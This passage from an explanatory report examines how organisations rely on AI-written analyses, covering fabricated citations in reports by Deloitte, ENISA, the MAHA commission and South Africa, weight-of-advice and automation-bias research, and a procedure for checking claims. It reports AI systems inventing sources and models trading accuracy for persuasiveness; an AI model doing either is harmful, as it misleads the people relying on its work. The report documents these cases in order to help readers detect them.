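The board may have read the analysis without being influenced by it. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the policy researcher Carol Weiss distinguished seven ways people use research, three of which are particularly relevant to AI analyses. People may use an analysis to choose between options, to see a problem differently, or to justify a choice they have already made. The depot analysis might help the board decide whether to close the depot. It might instead lead the directors to ask why the company depends so heavily on one customer. Or the operations director might have made up his mind in March and asked for supporting figures in May.

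Dates can help show whether an analysis influenced a decision or only justified it afterwards. If the company gave the landlord notice before anyone ran the analysis, the analysis can't have caused the closure. The instruction to the AI is also revealing, since "Should we close the depot?" and "Write the case for closing the depot" are different requests. A language model can write in a minute a justification that might once have taken an analyst a week. There can be good reasons to want one, such as explaining a decision to staff, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the decision was right.

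Martha Feldman and James March observed in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that organisations gather more information than they use, gather some of it after deciding, and still ask for more. One reason they gave is that gathering information lets managers show that they decide carefully. A thick file of analyses, which AI makes easy to produce, is therefore weak evidence that analysis shaped a decision.

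Changes in how people see a problem are the hardest to trace. Weiss thought that social research perhaps most often enters policy this way, through ideas that spread gradually until nobody connects them with a particular study. If a director thinks of the depot as "spare capacity" because an AI summary used that phrase a year ago, the board papers probably won't show this.

### Three reports by Deloitte

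Three public bodies have ended up in disputes over the use of AI in reports they bought from the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Region (2025).

Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool, on the department's system, to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a prepared summary of a court case and to complete and format draft citations, which the firm called publishing-related tasks. Staff reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

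The published report cited two books and an article that don't exist, and attributed a quotation to court orders that don't contain it. A journalist raised the errors in August 2025. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a senior official complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never told the department that AI was the cause. The department therefore knew about the AI that analysed the code, but not about the AI that produced the false citations. Deloitte later conceded this, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The firm refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

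Officials had looked at the footnotes before Deloitte delivered the report. In an email of 1 July 2025, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, an official listed broken links as "formatting issues". Several had a stray space in the web address, so formatting may have been the only problem. But a link can also fail because the source doesn't exist, and the official didn't raise that possibility in the email.

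Deloitte maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible if AI only garbled references to works the staff had read, but then each false reference should correspond to a real one. HRD quotes Christopher Rudge, the academic who exposed the errors, as finding that the corrected report had five or more references in place of a single invented one. Critics took this to suggest that the original claims had no clear basis in evidence, though Deloitte may just have been more careful the second time. Dated drafts could help settle the question by showing whether the staff had a source when they wrote each claim or looked for one afterwards.

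According to HRD, the corrected report mentions only the AI that analysed the code. A reader who used the report to find the cause of the false citations would investigate the wrong system.

Nobody has publicly identified a decision that changed because of the AI errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had started work on the report's urgent recommendations, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), and continued after the errors came out. It later planned to restart paused parts of the system from 26 October 2026, but People Matters attributes the pause to unlawful payment cancellations, not the citation errors. Others used the report to support views they already held. The welfare organisation ACOSS said it "confirms what we already knew" and called for an end to the system.

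The false citations in Newfoundland and Labrador were closer to the substance of the advice. The Canadian province paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for staffing its health service, which it published in May 2025. That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that the plan cited research papers that don't exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the plan based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on invented papers. CTV News describes one such paper, on the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, in a plan meant to guide ten years of hiring. A province deciding whether to recruit at home or abroad would want that evidence. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not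 to write the report, and that it stood by its recommendations.

No public evidence shows that the province knew about the AI beforehand. The province added provisions on AI risks to its contract templates on 2 December, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Canadian Accountant reports that suppliers must now declare any intended use of AI and that the province may audit that use. There is no public evidence that the false sources or their exposure changed any hiring decision.

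The third dispute, in Wellington, New Zealand, is the least informative about AI. In November 2025, the city council released a NZ$435,000 report in which Deloitte found that the council had 330 more staff than it should. On 1 September 2026, Mayor Andrew Little said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, notes that Little didn't say which parts. Deloitte had said the week before that it uses AI tools where appropriate and that a person must sign off any findings. Neither statement establishes what AI did or whether the council knew about this when it received the report.

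The errors are better documented. According to Wong, Deloitte had counted some employees twice by including vacant roles, and had used three-year-old employment data from the New Zealand Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group. A council paper also found that the firm had counted every employee at a full-time salary and treated roles with "project" in the title as duplicates. People can make these mistakes without AI. The council paper gave 284 as a more accurate figure than 330, before allowing for other possible errors.

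The figure of 330 had also circulated without its caveats. According to PSA (2025), a statement by the public service union, the fine print warned against basing decisions on the report's assumptions until someone had validated them. In *Taxpayers' Union welcomes Wellington three-year plan, but says more savings needed* (2026), the New Zealand Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group, cited savings from the report to argue for further cuts. Deloitte had used the group's data, so the group may have been citing some of its own information under the consulting firm's name.

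Nobody has shown that the report changed a staffing decision. The council had removed 58 roles in the months before the release, according to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025). Changes that matched some of the report's recommendations were already under way, according to Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025). Someone who looked only for matching changes might credit the report with decisions that managers had made without it. Dated drafts would also help here, because managers may have seen the findings before the public did.

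### What to keep on record

US intelligence agencies have a written standard for analysis that addresses many of these losses. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. The directive ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. It also separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, and that confidence depends partly on the quality of the evidence.

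A depot briefing in this style might read: "Closing the depot is likely (60%) to save £2.0 million, but would lose £1.0 million if volumes fell. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because the 60% is one sales manager's guess. The landlord's offer is worth £1.2 million and doesn't depend on volumes." The board could see from these three sentences that closing the depot may be a mistake.

The directive was written for human analysts, so the record for an AI-generated analysis should also include the system's name and version, the instruction, the material people supplied, the original output and any later edits. In the Australian case, for example, anyone with both versions of the court summary could quickly tell whether the false quotation was there before the AI shortened it.

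A language model can easily imitate the style of ICD 203 by writing "likely" or "moderate confidence" with no calculation or evidence, so the record should show where the 60% came from as well as the number. Keeping all of this for every decision would take a lot of work, and Hill recognises that preserving qualifications can cause delay, overload and defensive paperwork. For a routine purchase, the name of the AI system and a link to its input may be enough. For the depot, the company should keep all four documents and a note of who objected and why.

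## Estimating how far people will follow an AI analysis

Good records can show what the depot company's directors read before they voted, but not how much it changed their views. Measuring that requires knowing what they thought beforehand. Psychologists have used a simple experiment to study this kind of influence for decades. The early studies mostly used human advisers, but much of the research on AI advice follows the same design.

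### Weight of advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, one person (the judge) estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a warehouse manager expects to need 100 pallets of stock next month. An AI forecasts 160, and she orders 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ordered 100 and 1 if she had ordered 160.

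The same weight, *w*, also determines how much of the forecast's error reaches the order. The order equals (1 − *w*) × her first estimate + *w* × the forecast, so its error is *w* times the forecast's error plus (1 − *w*) times her own. If the warehouse needs only 100 pallets, the forecast was 60 too high and her order is 30 too high. If it needs 160, the forecast was right and her order is 30 too low, because she gave her first estimate half the weight. If it needs 120, her estimate was 20 too low and the forecast was 40 too high, so her order is only 10 too high, which is closer than either.

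Researchers often treat 0.5 as a sensible weight for one other person's estimate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but most people give less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.37 when people had no particular reason to think the advice good or bad, 0.48 when the description suggested it was good, and 0.32 when it suggested it was poor. Even people with a reason to doubt the adviser therefore moved, on average, about a third of the way towards the advice.

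*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for why people give advice little weight. People stay too close to the first number they thought of, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The second suggests that an AI report that includes its reasons might move people further than a bare number.

A weight of 0.5 is best only when both sources are about equally accurate. In the table, one source has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 pallets and the other 20. The errors are independent, and neither source tends to be too high or too low.

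| Weight given to the AI | Typical error of the order if the AI is the better forecaster | Typical error of the order if the manager is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

How much weight a manager should give an AI forecast depends on how accurate it is compared with her own, so a high weight is not in itself over-reliance. Suppose the two forecasts have independent errors, typically 10 units for the better forecaster and 20 for the other. If the AI is better, the best weight for its forecast is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8, and a manager who cautiously gives it 0.3 does worse than one who just copies it. If the manager is better, 0.3 is close to ideal, and copying the AI doubles her error.

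The calculation fails if the errors are not independent. If the manager's estimate and the forecast both use last year's sales figures, and those figures are wrong, averaging the two leaves the shared mistake in place. An average weight can also hide very different behaviour. Ten managers with an average weight of 0.5 may all be moving halfway towards the forecast, or five may be ignoring it while the other five copy it. In the second case, if the forecast is 60 pallets too high, five managers pass on the entire error.

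A company can measure how much weight its staff give an AI forecast by asking them, in a sample of cases, to write down their own estimate before they open it. For yes-or-no decisions, it can count how often people who disagreed with the AI changed their minds. In both cases it should calculate separate results for correct and incorrect advice, because knowing that a team follows 80% of recommendations doesn't show whether it can tell good ones from bad.

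### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. A clerk might pay a false invoice because the system marked it as genuine, or miss one because the system raised no alarm. The second error is harder to notice because there was no suggestion to question.

People can be inaccurate when they describe how much they rely on automated advice. In an aviation experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert that told them to shut down an engine. All of them did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would reduce the engine to idle after such an alert.

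People may avoid relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which is called *algorithm aversion*. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

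Many later writers cited this as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people can give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. The researchers told some of them that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The true answer was 164 pounds, so moving further towards the advice generally made guesses more accurate. Other researchers who predicted the outcome of a similar experiment expected people to follow the human advice more.

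The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they could adjust their estimates part of the way towards its estimate. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one source outright, and the aversion appeared among those who had seen the model make errors. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. They also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of a stranger's.

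How far people follow an algorithm also depends on the task. In earlier research, people preferred their friends' recommendations to an algorithm's for books, films and jokes, which is reasonable because a friend may know what they find funny. Expertise also reduces reliance. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave less weight to algorithmic advice than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

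The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. Holding people accountable for accuracy has reduced automation bias in some experiments, presumably because they check more carefully. But an official who must defend a decision may find it safer to say that she followed the system. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether her organisation punishes people for making bad decisions or for departing from the recommendation.

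Staff in the same department may therefore follow a new forecasting tool too closely for months, then abandon it after one embarrassing miss. In the first case in the table, a manager who goes back to her own estimates doubles her typical error from 10 pallets to 20.

### Learning when not to follow

People could avoid both problems if they learned from experience how reliable an AI is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The questions were hard, and people in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed one version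 of the model to always argue for the right answer, another to always argue for the wrong one, and a third to argue for each half of the time.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% for the accurate assistant and 48% for the inaccurate one, which the researchers count as equally persuasive. Participants' reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

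Feedback protects people mainly from an AI that is often wrong. In the first experiment, which had 123 students, the accurate assistant argued for a false answer in its final conversation with 24 of them. These students moved towards that answer about as far as the whole group moved on average. The estimate is rough because so few people were involved, but the result makes sense, since four correct answers in a row are good evidence that the fifth will be correct.

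The advisory AI in the earlier worked example was right 97% of the time, so it resembles the accurate assistant. The example assumed that people adopt 70% of its wrong analyses, close to the 67% in the experiment. Feedback would not lower the adoption rate to 21%, because staff would mostly learn, correctly, that the AI is reliable. They would need a way to recognise the unusual cases where it fails.

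Students who answer puzzles for course credit and can't look anything up differ a lot from accountants with access to the company's records. The result about feedback is probably the most useful for organisations, because many of them get so little feedback. The warehouse manager learns every month how many pallets she needed, but the manager who approves refunds may never hear that she approved a false claim, and a recruiter doesn't find out how well the rejected candidates would have done. In the last two jobs, people may learn very little about an AI's accuracy even after years of using it.

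The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers. Participants followed the model 83% of the time and the humans 65%. They also gave the model more credit than the humans for a good record, which is a little odd, since a run of correct answers is useful evidence about either kind of adviser.

### Following a biased shortlist

Recruiters rarely have a correct answer to compare with their choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how AI recommendations affect people in this position. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and got usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Two of the four were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group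 the participant was assigned to. Anyone who picked three suitable people therefore had to favour either the white or the non-white candidates.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were as follows:

| AI recommendations | Probability of a majority-white shortlist |
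|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Equal numbers from both groups | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

The moderate bias towards white candidates was realistic because the researchers had measured it in three language models that ranked similar CVs. Those models favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, almost the same as the participants' 75%. Participants followed the opposite bias just as closely, so they were not simply using the AI as an excuse to act on a preference they already had. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

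The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate, and they might reasonably have thought that the AI had noticed something. The experiment doesn't show whether people would follow a biased AI to a worse candidate, because the AI never recommended the unsuitable one and the researchers excluded rounds in which a participant picked him.

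The harm is visible only when someone adds up many shortlists. Each shortlist is defensible, but together they turn an even split into a three-to-one split. A careful reviewer who checks whether the people on a shortlist are qualified will find that they are, so human review offers little protection against this kind of bias.

Most participants were not professional recruiters, and four minutes is short, although the researchers chose it to match real screening. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before seeing the CVs appeared to choose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often. The individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so an employer should not rely on such a test to offset the influence of a biased tool.

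### When advice improves the work

In some experiments, people did best by following the AI closely. In 2023 the consulting firm BCG tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on more than 750 of its own consultants. On a creative task, developing ideas for a new product, about 90% of those with GPT-4 improved, and they performed 40% better than consultants without it. Those who tried to improve on its output generally did worse than those who left it unchanged. On a business problem beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 did 23% worse than those without.

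The experiment is still good evidence that the same people can benefit from relying closely on AI for one task and do worse by relying on it for another. The consultants were experienced in both kinds of work, yet they evidently did not know when to stop following the AI. Because GPT-4 is now several generations old, the results do not show which tasks a current model does badly.

The same tool could also help some people and harm others at the same task. Suppose a retailer gives an AI adviser to the managers of 40 shops and compares those shops with similar ones that don't have it. After six months, profits are 15% higher at the 20 shops that were already doing well and 15% lower at the 20 that were struggling, so the average difference is zero.

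The struggling managers might have asked the AI about harder problems, or the successful managers might have been better at picking out the useful suggestions. If difficulty explains the results, a company should restrict what staff ask. If selection does, the staff who most need advice are the least able to use it safely, and giving everyone the same tool may widen the gap between struggling and successful staff. In either case, a company that looked only at the average would conclude that the tool did nothing.

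### Staff who bring their own AI

An employee who receives a recommendation from the company's system may ask her own chatbot for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri studied this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), using an online game in which 69 participants played a city manager forecasting municipal figures. When participants saw advice from both a company AI and a personal AI, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and the rest to the two AIs combined.

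Two systems built on the same model or the same public data may share an error. If both forecasts are 60 pallets too high, an employee who gives them two-thirds of the weight adds 40 surplus pallets to her order, and she is probably more confident in it because the two systems agreed.

Liu and Sinchaisri also work out how an adviser might respond. Suppose a planner is sure that the right order is 160 pallets, and knows that the warehouse manager starts from 100 and averages it with every figure she hears. If she hears only from him, he has to say 220, since (100 + 220) ÷ 2 = 160. If she also consults a chatbot that says 130, he has to say 250, since (100 + 250 + 130) ÷ 3 = 160. But he doesn't know whether she will consult it, and no single number works in both cases. If he says 250 and she doesn't consult it, she orders 175. If he says 220 and she does, she orders 150.

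In the game, a simple adjustment of this kind reduced the average error but did not remove it. It also creates problems that the model leaves out. Someone who later traced the decision would find a recommendation of 250 pallets that nobody had believed. If the manager realised that the planner was exaggerating, she would start to discount what he told her, and he would have to exaggerate more.

### Written argument

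Most of these experiments gave people a number or a choice between options, but much of the AI-generated analysis in organisations is prose, which can persuade by giving reasons. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, having a conversation with the language model was considerably more persuasive than just being told which answer it had chosen.

In the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

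Telling a model to present facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral appeals worked less well than the simple instruction. Adapting the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model.

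The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a system combining everything that made a model more persuasive would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average system they tested made between five and six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

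The false claims do not seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among arguments with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more convincing. Persuasiveness apparently depended on the number of claims, and accuracy fell as the models made more of them. A manager who judges reports by how much evidence they seem to contain therefore has reason to check a report full of specific facts more carefully than a plain one.

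AI may also be more persuasive than the people arguing against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. If one director uses AI to write the case for closing the depot and another writes the case against it herself, the first paper may be more persuasive even if the case for closing is weaker.

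The figures for political opinion can't be applied directly to the office, because they measure changes in survey answers, and people's actions can be harder to change than their opinions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants preferred the AI's advice but made the same decisions about donating money as people who had received advice from a human or none at all. The effect on political opinion also partly fades, with about 40% remaining after a month in the one follow-up that Hackenburg and colleagues ran. Their participants were also paid to take part, whereas a busy manager may read only the first page of an analysis.

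Other differences point the other way. Many people already have a view on immigration or taxes, which may be part of how they see themselves, but few have a settled view on whether to renew a software contract. A report on the contract may therefore meet less resistance. And once the company signs, it no longer matters much whether the manager still finds the argument convincing a month later.

The instruction given to the AI is probably the best guide to how well the findings transfer. Hackenburg's models were told which side to take. An operations director who asks an AI to "write the case for closing the depot" does nearly the same. An analyst who asks "Should we close the depot?" does not, although the AI may still lean one way. The findings therefore apply most directly to sales proposals, bids and internal papers commissioned to support a choice. Such a document is likely to persuade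 a decision-maker more than its evidence warrants.

### When strong reliance is justified

A company can reasonably let staff follow an AI's demand forecasts almost automatically if it has compared them with actual demand and found them more accurate than the staff's own. A manager still has a reason to change a forecast when she knows something it does not include, such as a customer's plan to close a factory. A general feeling that the number looks high is a weaker reason. The company can test whether acting on such feelings improves accuracy by comparing the errors in the forecasts managers changed with the errors in the AI's original versions.

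The potential loss matters as well as the error rate. In the refund example, unread approval was profitable only when fewer than about 9% of the recommendations were wrong. A company that knows its error rate is 2% can approve recommendations unread and use the time it saves to check a sample. A company that has never measured the rate has no basis for doing this, even if its staff are satisfied with the tool.

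Strong reliance on the AI is much harder to justify for the depot closure. The company may close one depot in ten years, so neither the AI nor the directors have a record on such decisions, and a good record on monthly forecasts is weak evidence that the AI can judge them. If the closure was a mistake, the directors would also find out too late to reverse it. They might still follow the analysis, but their confidence in it would have to come from examining its reasons and assumptions.

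Hiring is a difficult case because it involves many decisions but provides little feedback about the people who were turned away. A recruiter may be right to think that the AI's choice is as good as her own for any single vacancy. But if its recommendations favour one group, following them in 500 decisions repeats the same bias each time, whereas 20 recruiters using their own judgement would at least have made different mistakes.

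## Checking an AI analysis before relying on it

The depot company's directors have no track record to rely on, so they have to check the analysis itself. They need to know which checks are worth their time.

### A checking procedure

1. Pick out the claims that would change the decision if they were false.
2. Open the source of each claim. Confirm that it exists and that the author, title and date match the reference.
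3. Find the passage that should support the claim and compare the two. Mark the support as full, partial or none.
4. Recompute the figures from the numbers in the source.
5. Look for missing evidence. Search for sources that disagree, and ask someone who knows the subject what they would have expected to see.
6. Record who checked which claim, against what, and what they found. List the claims that nobody checked.

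The three grades in step 3 come from *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which presents a method for scoring AI research reports. A claim scores 1 if it is fully supported, 0 if partially supported and −1 if unsupported. A report with 20 claims, of which 14 are fully supported, four partially supported and two unsupported, has an average score of (14 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.6. A company can use this average to compare two AI systems, but for a single decision it matters more which two claims are unsupported.

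The record should describe each check precisely, including whether someone only opened the links or also confirmed the claims. A director who sees only the word "checked" will probably assume that the claims were confirmed.

### A memo about phishing

Suppose a company's head of security asks an AI how to divide next year's budget. In a memo, the AI recommends spending three times as much on stopping phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software) as on fixing software vulnerabilities, on the grounds that phishing accounts for 60% of intrusions and vulnerabilities for 21.3%. The memo cites *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), an annual report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

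The source exists, and its summary lists phishing as the dominant way in, at 60%. A checker who read only the summary would mark the claim as fully supported, but two pages later the report breaks the cases down by outcome. About 27% of the phishing cases led to an intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of the vulnerability cases. Out of every 100 cases, that is about 16 known intrusions through phishing (60 × 0.27) and about 15 through vulnerabilities (21.3 × 0.7). The outcomes of the rest are unknown.

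Phishing may still be the bigger problem. If just one in eight of the phishing cases with unknown outcomes led to an intrusion, phishing would have caused more intrusions than vulnerabilities, even if every vulnerability case led to one. But the figures don't justify a three-to-one budget. The memo also leaves out what each measure costs and how many intrusions it would prevent. The head of security needs that information more than the share of cases.

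The same report could mislead a reader interested in spying, which accounts for 7.2% of the recorded activity. ENISA's analysts warn in their methodology that spying campaigns typically become public six months to more than four years later, whereas ransomware criminals often announce their attacks themselves. A memo that quoted the 7.2% without this warning would be accurate but would make spying look rarer than it probably is.

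### False references in three official documents

According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two ENISA reports from October and November 2025 because many passages seemed inconclusive and links didn't work. The magazine Der Spiegel reported that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports (5.3%) were incorrect. A language model could easily have produced one of the faulty addresses, which was for a Microsoft page but contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

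ENISA admitted "human errors" and said it had let AI make minor editorial revisions. This confirms that the agency used AI, but the evidence that AI produced the bad links is the pattern of the errors. Both entries in the corrected *Threat Landscape*'s change log, from December 2025 and January 2026, read "References edited", so by the agency's own account its findings didn't change. The percentages in the phishing example come from ENISA's collection of 4,875 incidents, so replacing a footnote would not normally alter them.

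The consequences were greater in South Africa, where the communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. At least 6 of its 67 sources didn't exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10% or more of the academic references, slightly higher than 6 out of 67. The public had until 10 June to comment, but the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April (Fasken, 2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes a statement that AI-generated citations were "the most plausible explanation". That judgement is weaker evidence than a record of who used which tool. The withdrawal removed every proposal in the draft, whether or not it depended on an invented source.

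In May 2025 the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. It had 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. Reporters for NOTUS found that seven of the sources appeared not to exist (*The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*), and dozens of other references had broken links, wrong authors or wrong issue numbers. PolitiFact interviewed academics about whether AI was responsible, but AI use remains a suspicion because outside experts can't settle the question without knowing how the commission wrote the report.

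The administration removed the seven references and said that the substance of the report remained the same. That could be true if other evidence supported the same claims. But the report had cited two of the missing studies to show that drug advertising led to more prescriptions for children. A checker should ask what other evidence supports that claim, and if there is none, the claim should be removed too.

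### Errors behind genuine references

False references are easy to find because checking them requires no knowledge of the subject and usually gives a clear answer in a minute or two. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined the ENISA reports. A citation to a paper that doesn't exist is also a reason to be more suspicious of a report's other references, since nobody can have read the paper before citing it.

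Finding a wrong inference takes longer, because someone has to read and understand the source. Confirming only that the cited papers existed would have missed three errors in the MAHA report. The report cited a real review as evidence that therapy alone works as well as psychiatric medicine or better, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that the review hadn't included therapy. Another claim, about screens and children's sleep, cited a study of college students. The report also said that antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose 800% between 1993 and 2009, but the study had found an eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005. The dates were wrong, and if "eightfold" means eight times as many, the percentage should have been 700%.

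Omissions are even harder to find because there is no sentence to check. The researcher who did the sleep study told NOTUS that she had done more relevant research that the commission could have used. Reading the footnotes would not have revealed this, so step 5 of the procedure includes asking someone who knows the subject.

A report can reach the wrong conclusion even if it cites and interprets every source correctly. References support statements, but a recommendation also depends on how the writer weighs those statements and what else the organisation could do. A paper on the depot could cite the lease, the cost records and the delivery figures accurately and still recommend closure because it omits the landlord's offer.

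"Deep research" systems search the web and write long reports with references. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models on this task and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures. When the models searched more, accuracy fell while the links looked as good as before. A reader who judges a report by its links can therefore miss factual errors.

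Estimates of accuracy vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the source supported the claim for 78% of references from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Anthropic's Claude with web search. On a 2026 test that used real users' requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tests used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures don't mean that AI got worse. In another system, whose references were about 85% accurate, most errors were unsupported inferences and inaccurate paraphrases, and fewer were invented sources.

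Newer models may do better, but even a 94% rate leaves a substantial risk of error when a decision depends on several claims. If it depends on eight, and each independently has a 94% chance of being supported by its source, the chance that all eight are supported is 0.94⁸, or 61%. If each claim has a 78% chance, the chance that all eight are supported is 14%.

It also helps to know where errors arise. Many deep research systems divide the work among several AI agents, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and Wang, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received. Agents that summarised a single document did well, but almost all the others made many mistakes. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of these were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes,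 such as relying on a source without citing it. If a company can see the summaries of individual documents, it can quickly find errors the system made in combining them by comparing the final report with the summaries.

### How many references to check

Someone should check every claim that the decision depends on. For the rest of a long report, checking a random sample of references can show whether they are generally sound, but small samples miss many errors.

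The South African policy had 6 false sources among its 67. A checker who picked ten sources at random would miss all six about 36% of the time. The first source picked has a 61/67 chance of being genuine. If it is, the second has a 60/66 chance, and so on, and multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.36. The table gives the chance of missing every faulty reference in each of the three documents.

| Document | Faulty references | 10 checks | 20 checks | 59 checks |
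|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft policy | 6 of 67 | 36% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 58% | 33% | 3% |
| MAHA report (invented sources only) | 7 of 522 | 87% | 76% | 43% |

A checker would have needed to open about 180 of the MAHA report's references for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven invented sources. They would have found some of the dozens of broken links and wrong authors much sooner.

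For a very long list with an error rate of *r*, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If the error rate is 5%, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A clean sample is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If 14% of a long list were false, 20 random checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time.

These calculations assume that the checker recognises every error she looks at. This is reasonable for invented sources but not for wrong inferences. If 5% of the claims contain a wrong inference and she spots only half of those she reads, each check has a 2.5% chance of revealing one, and she needs 119 checks instead of 59.

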